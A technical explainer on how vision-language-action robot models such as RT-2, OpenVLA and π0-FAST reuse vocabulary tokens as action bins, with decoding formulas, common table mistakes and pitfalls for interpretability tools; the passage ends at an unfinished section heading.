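# Interpreting robot policies that reuse word tokens as action bins

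## How word tokens are turned into robot commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start from a base model, a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The term VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, as Kadam and Parsa note in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

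RT-2 and the later open-source model OpenVLA produce movements the way a language model produces words. Their designers divided the range of each dimension of movement (such as left to right, or the turn of the wrist) into 256 intervals, called action bins, and used an entry from the model's vocabulary to represent each bin. An entry used this way is called an action token. If it already existed in the base model, it is a reused token, with both a word meaning, which it had in text, and an action meaning, which is the bin it now represents.

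A token's double meaning, as both a word and an action bin, doesn't interfere with controlling the robot, because the controller uses only the bin. But it matters to people who study the network's internals, because several of their tools translate internal vectors into vocabulary entries.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer splits an unfinished sentence such as "Put the carrot in the" into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, which commonly has tens of thousands of entries. The model receives only these numbers. For each one, it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the token's input row or embedding.

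These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every layer and every position in the sequence the model holds one vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Part of each layer, the attention step, carries information between positions, so that the hidden state at the final "the" can take up the fact that a carrot and the word "in" came before. The other part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron becomes active to the extent that the hidden state matches a pattern, and it then adds a fixed vector of its own, the value vector, scaled by that activity. With aᵢ for the activity of neuron i and vᵢ for its value vector, the update is:

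h ← h + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

After the last layer comes the output step. The model rescales the final hidden state and compares it with a second set of vectors, the output rows, of which there is one per vocabulary entry. (Stacked together they form the unembedding matrix.) The comparison is a dot product, and its result is the token's logit, a raw score:

zₜ = uₜ · h

The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

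pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, and "bowl" scored 5, "pan" 3 and "sky" 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 148, 20 and 1, so "bowl" gets 88% of the probability, "pan" 12% and "sky" less than 1%. The model picks "bowl", uses the input row for "bowl" as the input at the next position, and repeats the process to choose the next token.

This arithmetic does not depend on the string attached to an entry. If further training changes when an entry's output row scores highly, the entry's use has changed, even though the tokenizer still prints the same string for it.

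### One control step

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model of 7 billion parameters made up of a vision encoder, a small connecting network called the projector, and the language model Llama 2. A control step begins with one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder combines DINOv2, which supplies fine spatial detail, with SigLIP, which supplies features closer to the meaning of what is in view. Both cut the image into patches, and the model joins their two descriptions of each patch into one vector. The projector then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's input rows. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) gives the count as 256 patch vectors per camera view. Each patch vector sits in the sequence as a word's input row would, but it has no vocabulary entry.

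The tokens of the instruction enter the same sequence. The language model processes the full sequence and, at the last position, scores every token in its vocabulary, as it would to predict the next word. The highest-scoring token becomes the first action token. The model then adds that token's input embedding to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one, repeating until it has seven: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for the gripper. Each token can therefore depend on those before it. According to Kim and colleagues, the seven runs take about a third of a second on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, so a robot on that hardware gets about three commands per second.

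A fixed rule then maps each action token to a bin and each bin to a value within the range for that dimension. OpenVLA's bins evenly divide the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. If that interval ran from 20 millimetres left to 20 millimetres right, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. RT-2's bins covered the full range from the smallest recorded value to the largest. OpenVLA uses percentiles instead because a few extreme movements would widen the range and make every bin coarser.

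All seven dimensions use the same 256 tokens, so a token's meaning as an action depends on its position in the sequence. For example, the token for bin 200 means a shift of the hand in the first position, a rotation in the fifth and a gripper setting in the seventh.

RT-2 has an eighth slot, at the front, which indicates whether the task is finished. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the instruction is "I'm hungry" and the desired output is a plan in words, "pick rxbar chocolate", followed by the action 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The 1 fills the termination slot. The next three numbers are shifts in position, all close to the middle of the 256 bins, and the three after that are rotations. The last number, 255, puts the gripper's extension in the top bin. The model produces the words and the movements in one string, using the same output rows for both.

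### Why designers reused existing tokens

Brohan and colleagues used a single string so that natural-language answers and robot actions would have the same format, and one model could train on both together without any new parameters. Only robot data could have trained a separate output layer for actions. Reusing word tokens lets the model apply every weight to both language and control. The OpenVLA team adds that a model with an ordinary language-model architecture can use existing software for training such models at large scale, with few changes to the code.

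The choice of tokens depended on the base model's vocabulary. RT-2 was built on two base models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 128 became the token "128". PaLM-E lacks these number tokens, so RT-2 instead reused the 256 tokens that occurred least often in text. OpenVLA also needed 256 tokens, but the Llama tokenizer reserves only 100 special tokens for later training. OpenVLA therefore followed the PaLM-E approach and assigned the bins to the last 256 entries of the vocabulary, which the paper describes as the least used.

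Brohan and colleagues had some reason to expect that a model would still work with word tokens reused as action bins. They liken this reuse to symbol tuning, in which researchers replace the usual labels in a set of tasks with arbitrary symbols, then train a language model on those tasks.

Their results show that a model trained this way keeps much of what the base model knew. On instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the numeral 3, the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 succeeded in 60% of trials. RT-1, a much smaller predecessor without a vision-language base model, succeeded in 17%. In a separate test on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 reached a 42% success rate when it started from the base model's weights and 9% when trained from scratch. These comparisons support starting from a base model, but none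 of them varied the choice of tokens, so they do not show whether a reused token's old meaning contributes anything to control.

### Two training recipes

RT-2 and OpenVLA use the same bins but are trained differently, and the difference affects how much word meaning to expect in an action token.

Brohan and colleagues used co-fine-tuning, their term for training on a mixture of robot recordings and the web data used to train the base models, which included image captions and questions about pictures. Robot data made up about 50% of the mixture for the PaLI-X version and about 66% for the PaLM-E version. On the test with unfamiliar scenes, the mixture raised the success rate compared with robot data alone from 52% to 63% for the 55-billion-parameter model, but only from 42% to 44% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Training on the mixture also encourages the PaLI-X version to retain both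 meanings of its number tokens, because "3" can still be the right answer to a question about a picture but represents a movement in a robot example.

When the prompt asks what action the robot should take, RT-2 also restricts its output to valid action tokens, so the robot can never receive a stray word as a command. On other prompts, it can sample from the whole vocabulary. Before the restriction applies, the model may have given a sizeable share of its probability to ordinary words, but the executed action would not show this. The action mass, which is the share of probability on action tokens, therefore has to be calculated from the unrestricted scores.

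OpenVLA trained on robot data alone: 970,000 recorded episodes, which the model went through 27 times, where one or two passes are typical for language models. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, counted only the action tokens. For one control step it is

L = −Σₖ log p(aₖ | image, instruction, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

with k running over the seven slots. The model got no credit for predicting the words of the instruction, or any other text.

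Robot training may leave the input and output rows for many words close to their old values, even though the model no longer outputs those words. For a single softmax prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's output row is (pₜ − yₜ)h, where h is the current hidden state and yₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A wrong token's row therefore moves away from h in proportion to the probability the token still receives. Once ordinary words get almost no probability in the action slots, their output rows almost stop changing. A token's input row gets no gradient if the token never occurs in an instruction or an action. By contrast, every robot example directly trains some of the action tokens' rows.

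Test results hint that the training recipe affects behaviour. *OpenVLA* compares its model with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that trained on a wider range of robots. OpenVLA did as well or better in every test category except concepts from the web. The OpenVLA team attributes RT-2-X's lead there to larger web pretraining and to co-fine-tuning. Since the two models also differ nearly eightfold in size, the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from co-fine-tuning.

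### The trouble with reading a model through its vocabulary

A tool that prints vocabulary items will print a word, or a piece of one, even when the model's output is a movement. Suppose someone inspects the PaLI-X version of RT-2 while it carries out one of its test instructions, "move banana near the sum of two plus one", and finds the token "3" in a middle layer. That token could be the answer to the sum, or it could equally be bin 3, a movement close to one end of the range. OpenVLA's action tokens are rarely used vocabulary entries, so the more likely mistake there is to see a list of odd fragments and dismiss a clear prediction of a movement as noise.

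The methods discussed here are the logit lens, weight projection and attribution. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to list the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Weight projection compares a vector stored in the weights, such as a value vector, with the output rows to list the tokens whose scores that vector raises. Attribution divides responsibility for an output, such as the logit of one action token, among the parts of the input: the instruction's words, the image patches and the action tokens already produced.

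### Where the design stands in 2026

Reusing word tokens with one bin per dimension is no longer the preferred way to control a robot, but it is still used. Kadam and Parsa sort the action outputs of current VLAs into seven families. They say bin tokens have the advantage of leaving the language model's output layer unchanged, but decode slowly and handle fast, dexterous motion poorly. They report that leading systems now default to flow matching, in which a separate module refines random noise over several steps into a smooth stretch of movement.

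The most consistent complaint about binning is that it is slow. Dong, Liu and colleagues calculate in *ActionCodec2* (2026) that an arm with seven dimensions that takes 15 commands per second needs 105 bin tokens per second. Their tokenizer, which merges symbols that tend to occur together, averages 8.8 tokens per second. Many policies also predict a chunk of several future steps at once, and the token count grows with the chunk's length. In *OAT* (2026), Liu, Han and colleagues describe binning as the most commonly used method of turning actions into tokens. They measured that binning needed 224 tokens and 517 milliseconds for a chunk of 32 steps, while their learned tokenizer needed 8 tokens and 27 milliseconds.

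The evidence on success rates is much less uniform. Three teams have used binning as a baseline on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two of the three papers are *ActionCodec* (2026), by Dong, Liu and colleagues, and *TOAST* (2026), by Shirai, Motoda and colleagues.

| Source | Binning baseline | Success with binning | Success with the proposed tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
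| Liu and colleagues | 256 bins, chunks of 32 steps | 14.4% | 56.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, *ActionCodec* | 1,000 bins | 53.4% | 95.5% |
| Shirai and colleagues | 256 bins, chunks of 10 steps | 89.5% | 91.4% |

The binning baseline ranges from 14% to 90% on the same benchmark, and its score depends as much on chunk length, base model and training as on the bins. In the *TOAST* experiments, where a chunk took only 70 tokens, the gap between binning and the proposed method was not statistically significant on the full training data. It was significant with a sixteenth of the demonstrations, where binning fell to 37.8% and the proposed method to 42.8%. Not every new paper compares its method with binning. In *ActionPiece*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite binning as the simple earlier design and test their tokenizer against more recent ones.

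Some of OpenVLA's team have moved away from action tokens. In OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues replaced the output layer with a small network that maps the final hidden states directly to continuous values, and had the model predict a chunk of eight steps in one pass. Average success on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times as fast. The continuous values were only one of several changes that contributed to these gains. The logit lens can't be used to read action tokens in such a model, because the model no longer uses the vocabulary to represent movements.

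Other systems use both kinds of output. The model in *π0.5* (2025) first trains for 280,000 steps on discrete tokens only, for both text and actions. Its action tokens come from FAST, a method that compresses a whole chunk of actions, so a single token no longer corresponds to one bin of one dimension. Training then continues for another 80,000 steps with an added flow-matching module, the action expert, which moves the robot. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also blocks the expert's training signal from reaching the language model. The paper's reason is that a new, randomly initialised module can disturb what the language model has learned. According to the paper, blocking the signal makes sense only if the language model also learns to predict actions as part of its own language output.

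A successor, *π0.7* (2026), also generates actions with a flow-matching expert, which has 860 million parameters. The paper describes 50 "action tokens" in that expert, but these are continuous vectors, one for each future step, and are not entries in any vocabulary. In hybrids like π0.5, a vocabulary readout of the language model can reveal at most the discrete actions it learned to predict in training, while the expert produces the commands sent to the motors.

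## Building the table from token to movement

To interpret OpenVLA through its vocabulary, an analyst first needs a lookup table for the 256 action tokens. Each row lists a token's id (its number in the vocabulary), the string the tokenizer prints for it, its bin, and the corresponding physical movement. Any id outside the table belongs to ordinary text.

The arithmetic has to come from the released code, because the paper simplifies it. *OpenVLA* describes 256 bins numbered from 0 to 255. In *modeling_prismatic.py*, the file that turns predicted tokens into movements, 256 edges divide the range into only 255 intervals. The difference would barely affect a robot's movements, but it is enough to shift every row of a table by one place.

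### From movement to token

Take a movement a in one dimension, such as a shift of the hand to the right. The 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the training data, written q01 and q99, set the scale:

x = 2(a − q01) / (q99 − q01) − 1

A movement at the 1st percentile becomes −1 and one at the 99th becomes +1. OpenVLA clips anything more extreme to these limits.

The 256 edges lie at equal distances from −1 to +1, so each interval is 2/255, or about 0.0078, wide. The bin number b is the number of edges at or below x. With half-brackets for rounding down, that is:

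b = ⌊255(x + 1)/2⌋ + 1

A value of −1 falls in bin 1. Only a value of exactly +1 reaches bin 256, which has no width.

The last step turns the bin into an entry of Llama 2's vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries numbered from 0:

id = 32000 − b

In the reference values for PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a reimplementation of this scheme, movements of −1, 0 and +1 get the ids 31999, 31872 and 31744. The ids fall as the movement rises because the formula subtracts the bin number, so a table sorted by rising id starts with the largest positive movement and ends with the largest negative one.

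### From token to movement

Decoding reverses these steps, except that it returns the centre of an interval, since the exact value within the interval is lost:

i = 32000 − id − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 254

x̂ = −1 + (2i + 1)/255

â = (x̂ + 1)(q99 − q01)/2 + q01

Here i is the position of the interval, counted from 0, and the hats mark decoded values.

Suppose again that the range for sideways shifts runs from 20 millimetres left to 20 right, so q01 is −0.02 metres and q99 is 0.02. A recorded shift of 0.005 metres to the right becomes x = 0.25. Then 255 × 1.25/2 is 159.375, which rounds down to 159, so the bin is 160 and the id is 31840. Decoding uses i = 159, which gives x̂ = −1 + 319/255, or about 0.251, and the robot gets a command of 0.00502 metres. The rounding error is 0.02 millimetres. With these percentiles, the error for a movement inside the range is at most half an interval,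 about 0.08 millimetres.

| Normalised movement | Bin | Token id | Decoded value | Shift with percentiles of ±20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 31999 | −0.996 | −19.92 mm |
| 0 | 128 | 31872 | 0 | 0 mm |
| 0.25 | 160 | 31840 | 0.251 | 5.02 mm |
| 0.995 | 255 | 31745 | 0.996 | 19.92 mm |
| +1 | 256 | 31744 | 0.996 | 19.92 mm |

The last two rows decode to the same movement. Id 31744 gives i = 255, which is clipped to the maximum of 254, the same value that id 31745 gives. So the 256 action tokens stand for only 255 different movements per dimension. The probability that the model assigns to the largest positive movement is the sum of the probabilities of both tokens.

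Id 31744 can be common in the training data, though it may look like a leftover. Every movement at or beyond the 99th percentile gets it, and so does an open gripper if the dataset records "open" as exactly 1. At the negative end, clipped movements instead share bin 1 with the ordinary movements in the lowest interval.

### One token, many movements

The formulas need a pair of percentiles, and OpenVLA has a different pair for each dimension of each training dataset. A row of the table is therefore complete only once the analyst has fixed both the slot and the dataset. With invented percentiles, id 31840 can mean any of the following:

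| Slot | Robot | Percentiles | Movement for id 31840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shift) | A | −20 and 20 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 1 (shift) | B | −50 and 50 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 1 (shift) | C | −10 and 30 mm | 15.0 mm |
| 4 (rotation) | A | −0.1 and 0.1 radians | 0.025 radians, about 1.4° |
| 7 (gripper) | A | not applied | 0.251 |

The middle token, 31872, means "stay still" for robots A and B, but it moves robot C's hand by 10 millimetres because C's percentiles are lopsided. To keep C's hand in place, the model has to output token 31936, which decodes to a shift of −0.04 millimetres.

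The gripper value usually isn't converted. A mask stored with the percentiles marks the dimensions to rescale, and the others keep their values between −1 and +1. Some setups then process the gripper value further. PyTorch offers one option that rounds it to −1 or +1 and another that flips its sign, because robots and simulators differ on whether a positive number opens or closes the gripper. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether a token opens or closes it.

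For these reasons, comparisons across datasets are safer in normalised units. The model's output layer scores token id 31840, and the conversion to millimetres happens afterwards, using a file of statistics. A neuron that raises this token's score in the first slot promotes a shift a quarter of the way from the middle of the range to its upper end. That shift could be 5 millimetres on one robot and 12.5 millimetres on another.

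The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the hidden state at the first action token produces the scores for the second. The scores for the first action token come from the end of the prompt, where the code adds an empty token (id 29871) after the final colon. According to a comment in a copy of *modeling_prismatic.py*, this matches the training inputs. If an analyst builds the prompt by hand and omits the empty token, the input no longer matches what the model was trained on.

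The image also shifts the token positions, because the code inserts the patch vectors directly after the token that marks the start of the text. With 256 patches, the twentieth token of the prompt sits at position 276 in the language model. Someone who looks up hidden states by counting tokens in the prompt will get those of image patches instead.

### What the overwritten tokens were

The string column holds the Llama 2 tokenizer's strings for ids 31744 to 31999, which can be looked up in UIC-R2-lab's public copy of the tokenizer file, *tokenizer.json*.

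These entries are single characters, including Chinese and Korean ones. They come at the end because of how SentencePiece, the software behind the Llama tokenizer, orders a vocabulary. A few special entries come first, then the 256 possible bytes, then the fragments and whole words built by merging shorter pieces. The single characters start around id 29871 and run from most to least frequent in the text sample from which SentencePiece built the vocabulary.

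OpenVLA did not remove these characters from the tokenizer. If an instruction contains one of them, the tokenizer still produces the same id, and the model receives an action token in the middle of the instruction. This should almost never happen in English instructions. Determining whether the old characters still matter to the model would require measurements on the weights.

Calling these tokens the "least used" in the vocabulary is only partly right. They are the rarest single characters in the tokenizer's sample, but that ranking leaves out the word fragments earlier in the list, and a fragment can be rarer than any character. It also doesn't reflect how often each token occurred in Llama 2's own training data. Outsiders can't count that because, as *OpenVLA* notes, the data is not public.

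The distinction matters because developers create the tokenizer and train the model in separate steps, often on different text. As a result, some tokens in the vocabulary appear rarely or never in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a method for finding these tokens without access to the training text, by looking for unusual patterns in the model's weights and then testing the candidates with prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the test confirmed 20 of 639 candidates as under-trained.

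The examples in *Fishing for Magikarp* are pieces of words, such as "oreferrer", a fragment of a keyword from web pages, and "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". These come from the earlier part of the vocabulary, which OpenVLA did not overwrite. Even if all 20 confirmed tokens had been among the last 256, 236 of the overwritten tokens would remain unconfirmed. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the overwritten tokens were blank before robot training began. But the test covered only the most suspicious tokens, so it does not prove that Llama 2 had learned the overwritten characters well.

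### When the model predicts an ordinary word

RT-2 restricts the choice to action tokens, but OpenVLA's released decoding function does not. If an ordinary word gets the highest score, the code puts its id through the same formula it uses for action tokens.

Every ordinary word has an id below 31744, so 32000 − id − 1 is at least 256. The limit reduces this to 254, the highest interval, so every ordinary word produces the largest positive movement, 0.996 in normalised units. With percentiles of ±20 millimetres, "bowl" in the first slot would shift the hand by 19.9 millimetres, and so would "carrot", a comma or the marker that ends a text.

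Ids from 32000 to 32063 instead decode to −0.996, the largest negative movement, because the formula gives a negative number, which the limit raises to 0. OpenVLA's *tokenizer config* assigns id 32000 to the padding token, which fills up short sequences when a computer processes several at once. The developers also enlarged the model's table of input and output rows to 32,064, a multiple of 64, so its ids run up to 32063.

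In total, 31,746 token ids map to the highest interval, 65 map to the lowest, and exactly one maps to each of the other 253. A log of the robot's commands is therefore ambiguous at the highest and lowest values. A command of 0.996 could be a deliberate large movement or the result of a stray word, and researchers can distinguish the two only by the token id. Anyone studying failures in which an arm lurches to one side should save the ids along with the commands.

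If generation stops early, the code decodes some prompt tokens as movements and assigns the action tokens to the wrong dimensions. It requests seven new tokens, then takes the last seven tokens of the whole sequence, including the prompt. Suppose the model produces two action tokens and then stops with the end-of-text marker. The last seven tokens are then four from the prompt, the two action tokens and the marker. The four prompt tokens decode to the largest positive value and fill all three shifts and the first rotation. The two action tokens, which the model predicted as shifts, become the second and third rotations. The marker sets the gripper. The robot receives seven valid-looking numbers, and the code gives no warning.

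### Finding errors in the table

A wrong table can look convincing, because most mistakes still give movements within the robot's range. The correct value for id 31840 is 0.251. Four common mistakes change it as follows:

| Mistake | Reading of id 31840 |
|---|---|
| Assuming that ids rise with the movement | −0.243 |
| Forgetting to subtract 1 when decoding | 0.259 |
| Using 32,064 as the vocabulary size | 0.753 |
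| Using robot B's percentiles for robot A | 0.251, but 12.5 mm instead of 5.0 mm |

It is easy to use the wrong vocabulary size, since the model's configuration lists 32,064. The released code subtracts the padding of 64 before decoding. Without that correction, every token shifts up by 64 bins, and roughly the top quarter of the range decodes to the same largest movement.

Encoding a movement and decoding it again with the same table does not reveal a reversed sign. If both directions use the same wrong rule, the errors cancel and the movement comes back intact. The ids have to come from somewhere else. One good source is the model itself: run it on frames from its training data, look up the tokens it predicts, and compare the decoded movements with the recorded ones. *OpenVLA* reports that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of action tokens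 correctly on the training data. With a correct table, most decoded movements should thus fall within half an interval of the recording. (DROID, one of the larger datasets, is a poor choice for this check. The model's accuracy on it stayed low, and the team dropped it for the final third of training.)

The way the decoded movements differ from the recorded ones helps identify the mistake. If they mirror the recorded ones, the ids are in reverse order. If they differ by a constant 0.0078 in normalised units, the bins are off by one. For robot A, this gap is about 0.16 millimetres, which is too small to notice by watching the arm. Wrong dataset statistics leave the normalised values correct but stretch or shift the physical ones, usually by a different amount in each dimension. When a model has statistics for several datasets, the code stops with an error if the user names none of them, but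 it runs without an error if the user names the wrong one.

Code borrowed from another project is a likely source of such mistakes, because several incompatible schemes share a name. The documentation of PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer* describes it as "RT-2 / OpenVLA style", but it divides the range into equal intervals and returns the plain bin index, which rises with the movement. With 256 intervals instead of 255, none is centred on zero, so a command to stay still decodes to 0.004. The public code for the π family of models gives a similar label to a binning scheme in *tokenizer.py*. That scheme is for a different base model, PaliGemma, and skips the last 128 entries of its vocabulary because they are special tokens, so OpenVLA's formula would point to the wrong rows.

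A single test value may not show that two binning rules differ. The π code also has a rule for the robot's measured state, such as its joint positions, which uses 257 edges and counts the bins from 0. Under that rule, 0 falls in bin 128 and 0.25 in bin 160, as in OpenVLA. The two rules agree for almost every value near +1 and differ by one for almost every value near −1. A test at −1 distinguishes them, because OpenVLA's rule gives bin 1 and the π state rule gives bin 0.

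## Which tokens designers have reused, and what the choice costs

OpenVLA's lookup table applies to only one choice of tokens, and other designers have chosen differently. Some reused tokens that the base model already used often, such as numbers, while others picked placeholders that never appear in ordinary text. The choice determines how much word meaning a token brings into robot training and how easily its printed string can mislead someone studying the model.

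### Integers

The PaLI-X version of RT-2 uses the integers from 0 to 255 as bins, and these tokens already have a very strong meaning as numbers. One clear advantage is that the order is the same in both uses, so 128 comes just before 129 as a number and as a bin. The sizes don't match, though. Bin 0 means the largest movement in the negative direction rather than no movement, and if the recorded range is symmetrical, the hand stays nearly still at 127 or 128. So what the base model learned about small and large quantities doesn't carry over directly to small and large movements.

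A string of integers also doesn't show which field each number fills. The format Brohan and colleagues describe has eight fields, but their sample target, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers, and a reader can't tell from the string which field is missing.

The integers from 256 to 1,000 have the same kind of token but aren't assigned to bins. A researcher with access to the weights could use them as a comparison to separate the effect of becoming an action token from the general effect of robot training.

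### Image coordinates

π0-FAST is a version of the π0 robot model that predicts its movements as FAST tokens. Its base model is PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. Some of its action tokens already had a job there: they marked positions in an image.

*FAST* (2025) takes about one second of movement and rescales each dimension to between −1 and +1. It then rewrites each dimension's curve as a sum of waves, with slow waves for the overall shape and fast ones for sudden changes. It scales and rounds the strengths of these waves and lists them with the slowest waves of all dimensions first. Byte-pair encoding, which many text tokenizers use, then merges frequent runs of these numbers into single tokens. Folding a T-shirt with two arms at 50 commands per second takes 53 tokens per second on average, compared with 700 for binning. However, one token can hold parts of several dimensions,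 and tokens with neighbouring IDs need not stand for similar movements.

The placement of these tokens follows from the π family's public code. In *tokenizer.py*, FAST token t gets the id

id = V − 1 − 128 − t

where V is the size of PaliGemma's vocabulary. OpenTau, a code library for training robot policies, lists this size as 257,152, so the formula becomes 257023 − t. The 128 skipped entries at the very end are tokens that PaliGemma uses to outline objects. Just before them come 1,024 location tokens, and a comment in OpenTau's tokenizer code (2026) gives their ids as 256000 to 257023. FAST tokens 0 to 1023 therefore fall exactly on the location tokens, in reverse order.

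The released FAST tokenizer has more tokens than that. *NORA* (2025), which describes a 3-billion-parameter VLA that uses the same tokenizer, gives the number as 2,048. π0-FAST maps the second half of these tokens to the last 1,024 entries of the vocabulary that PaliGemma took from the language model Gemma. *Support for PI0+FAST (#921)*, by Aubakirova, Cadene and Palma, ports π0-FAST to the robotics library LeRobot and also skips the last 128 tokens. The port's default settings freeze the output layer, so fine-tuning doesn't change the output rows from the starting checkpoint.

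*FAST* describes its action tokens as replacing the least used tokens in the vocabulary. Location tokens may well be rare in text, but PaliGemma uses them to locate objects. Four of them give the corners of a box, each coordinate running from 0 to 1023 (Ji, 2024, *Gemma explained*). In Ji's example, a box around a cat starts at 382 down and 637 across.

This makes a vocabulary readout especially easy to misread. In π0-FAST, the location token for 382 has the same id as FAST token 641, which encodes a fragment of a movement. If the readout shows that id while the robot reaches for a cup, a researcher could mistake it for the cup's position. To check whether it represents position or movement, the researcher could move the cup in the image while keeping the required movement similar, or compare the readout with PaliGemma's output when prompted for the cup's bounding box.

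Two mistakes can put the table in the wrong place. The printout of PaliGemma in Ji's post shows 257,216 rows, which the post gives as the sum of 256,000, 1,024 and 128, but those numbers add up to 257,152. Using the larger number shifts every id by 64 and places the first 64 FAST tokens on the tokens for outlining objects. OpenTau's developers also warn that the standard PaliGemma tokenizer splits the typed name of a location token into seven pieces with unrelated ids, so an analyst should start from the id instead of looking up the name.

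In π0-FAST, the token strings also affect control. To recover a movement, *tokenizer.py* turns the predicted ids into text, extracts what follows "Action:", and tokenizes it again. If the text splits into different tokens the second time, the movement changes. The robot's measured state also enters the prompt as ordinary integers from 0 to 255, so a "128" in a readout is more likely to concern the state than an action. A reader used to RT-2 would expect the opposite.

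### Rare characters and placeholders

OpenVLA and the PaLM-E version of RT-2 reuse rare tokens, whose original meanings are weaker than those of integers and may vary a lot from token to token. Some of OpenVLA's tokens are Chinese characters, so someone reading its output might conclude that the model has switched to Chinese.

Placeholders, which developers of language models often reserve in the vocabulary for later use, come closer to having no old meaning. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ten of them in Google's Gemma 3 for one version of its robot model, VLM2VLA. Ids 262035 to 262044 replaced the digits 0 to 9. The model then wrote a downward movement of 0.023 metres as an ordinary minus sign, the placeholder for 0, an ordinary decimal point, and the placeholders for 0, 2 and 3.

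These placeholders are action tokens in a looser sense, because each one stands for a digit instead of a bin. The placeholder for 2 can mean two metres, two centimetres or two millimetres, depending on its place in the number. A readout at one position can show which digit the model gives the highest probability, but you need the surrounding sequence to tell how far the hand will move.

### New tokens and ordinary digits

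Designers can avoid old meanings by adding new tokens to the vocabulary. NORA adds FAST's 2,048 tokens to the vocabulary of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL. This enlarges the table of input and output rows, and the new rows have to be trained entirely on robot data.

You can't tell from a token's name whether it is new to a model. OpenTau's code can make the same 1,024 location tokens available in both PaliGemma and Gemma 3. PaliGemma already has these tokens, with embedding rows trained in the base model, which used them to mark places in images. Gemma 3 lacks them, so the code appends 1,024 rows of random numbers and copies nothing from PaliGemma.

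The main version of VLM2VLA takes the opposite approach and writes movements as ordinary text. A command might read "[-0.002, -0.004, -0.023, 1.0]", with three shifts in metres and a 1 for an open gripper. The word meaning and the action meaning largely agree, since the token "2" stands for the digit 2 in both. A readout can still leave it unclear what place value the digit has and whether it belongs to a command.

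Writing numbers out is slow. This command contains 14 digits, as well as signs, decimal points and brackets, while binning would need four tokens. VLM2VLA also writes a short plan in words before each group of commands. The plan and commands together took a median of 6.1 seconds on an A100 graphics processor.

### Neighbouring bins, unrelated tokens

Bins 160 and 161 stand for almost the same movement, but the training loss does not reflect this. If the recorded movement falls in bin 160 and the model gives that bin 40% of the probability, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. It is the same whether the other 60% is all on bin 161, which is a sixth of a millimetre away on a robot with a range of ±20 millimetres, or all on bin 31, which is 20 millimetres away.

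The model has to learn the order of the bins from examples, and the output rows it starts with affect how hard this is. Suppose all these rows have length 1, and a training step moves the hidden state a small distance ε in the direction of the row for bin 160. The score of bin b then changes by

Δz_b = ε (u_b · u₁₆₀)

If the rows for 160 and 161 have a dot product of 0.9, bin 161 gains 90% as much as bin 160, so an example of one movement also teaches the model about its neighbour. If the rows are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and bin 161 gains almost nothing.

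The robot model MolmoAct (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also uses 256 bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Lee and colleagues take the last 256 entries of the tokenizer for Qwen2, a family of language models, and find the symbols from which the tokenizer builds each entry. These symbols stand for bytes, because Qwen2's tokenizer works on bytes. They then assign the entries to the bins in order, so that neighbouring bins get neighbouring symbols. According to Lee and colleagues, these neighbours share similar characters, which makes their starting rows more suitable and shortens training considerably.

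Assigning tokens in order is not enough by itself, since OpenVLA's formula also runs through the vocabulary without jumps. The difference must come from which tokens are neighbours. In OpenVLA, neighbouring tokens are characters with similar frequencies but little else in common. Sharing a character doesn't guarantee that two tokens have similar rows either, because the model never receives the characters inside a token. The rows become similar only if training on text makes them so. Anyone with the base model's weights can test this by comparing the rows of neighbouring tokens before robot training.

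As evidence of faster training, Lee and colleagues compare MolmoAct with another robot model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. MolmoAct's pre-training took 9,216 GPU hours, compared with 50,000 for GR00T N1.5. The two models differ in much more than their action tokens, so this fivefold difference doesn't show how much the ordering contributed. An ablation could isolate its effect by training MolmoAct twice on the same data, once with the 256 symbols in order and once with them shuffled, and keeping everything else fixed. A later release under the MolmoAct name, *MolmoAct2-FAST Tokenizer*, reimplements FAST, whose tokens don't form a single scale of movement.

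The order problem also affects how people read results. If the five highest-scoring tokens at some layer of RT-2 are 126 to 130, readers can easily see that they represent similar actions. In OpenVLA, five neighbouring bins appear as five unrelated characters, so the same agreement looks like confusion. Analysts should convert the tokens to bins before judging how certain the model is.

### Does a matching word help?

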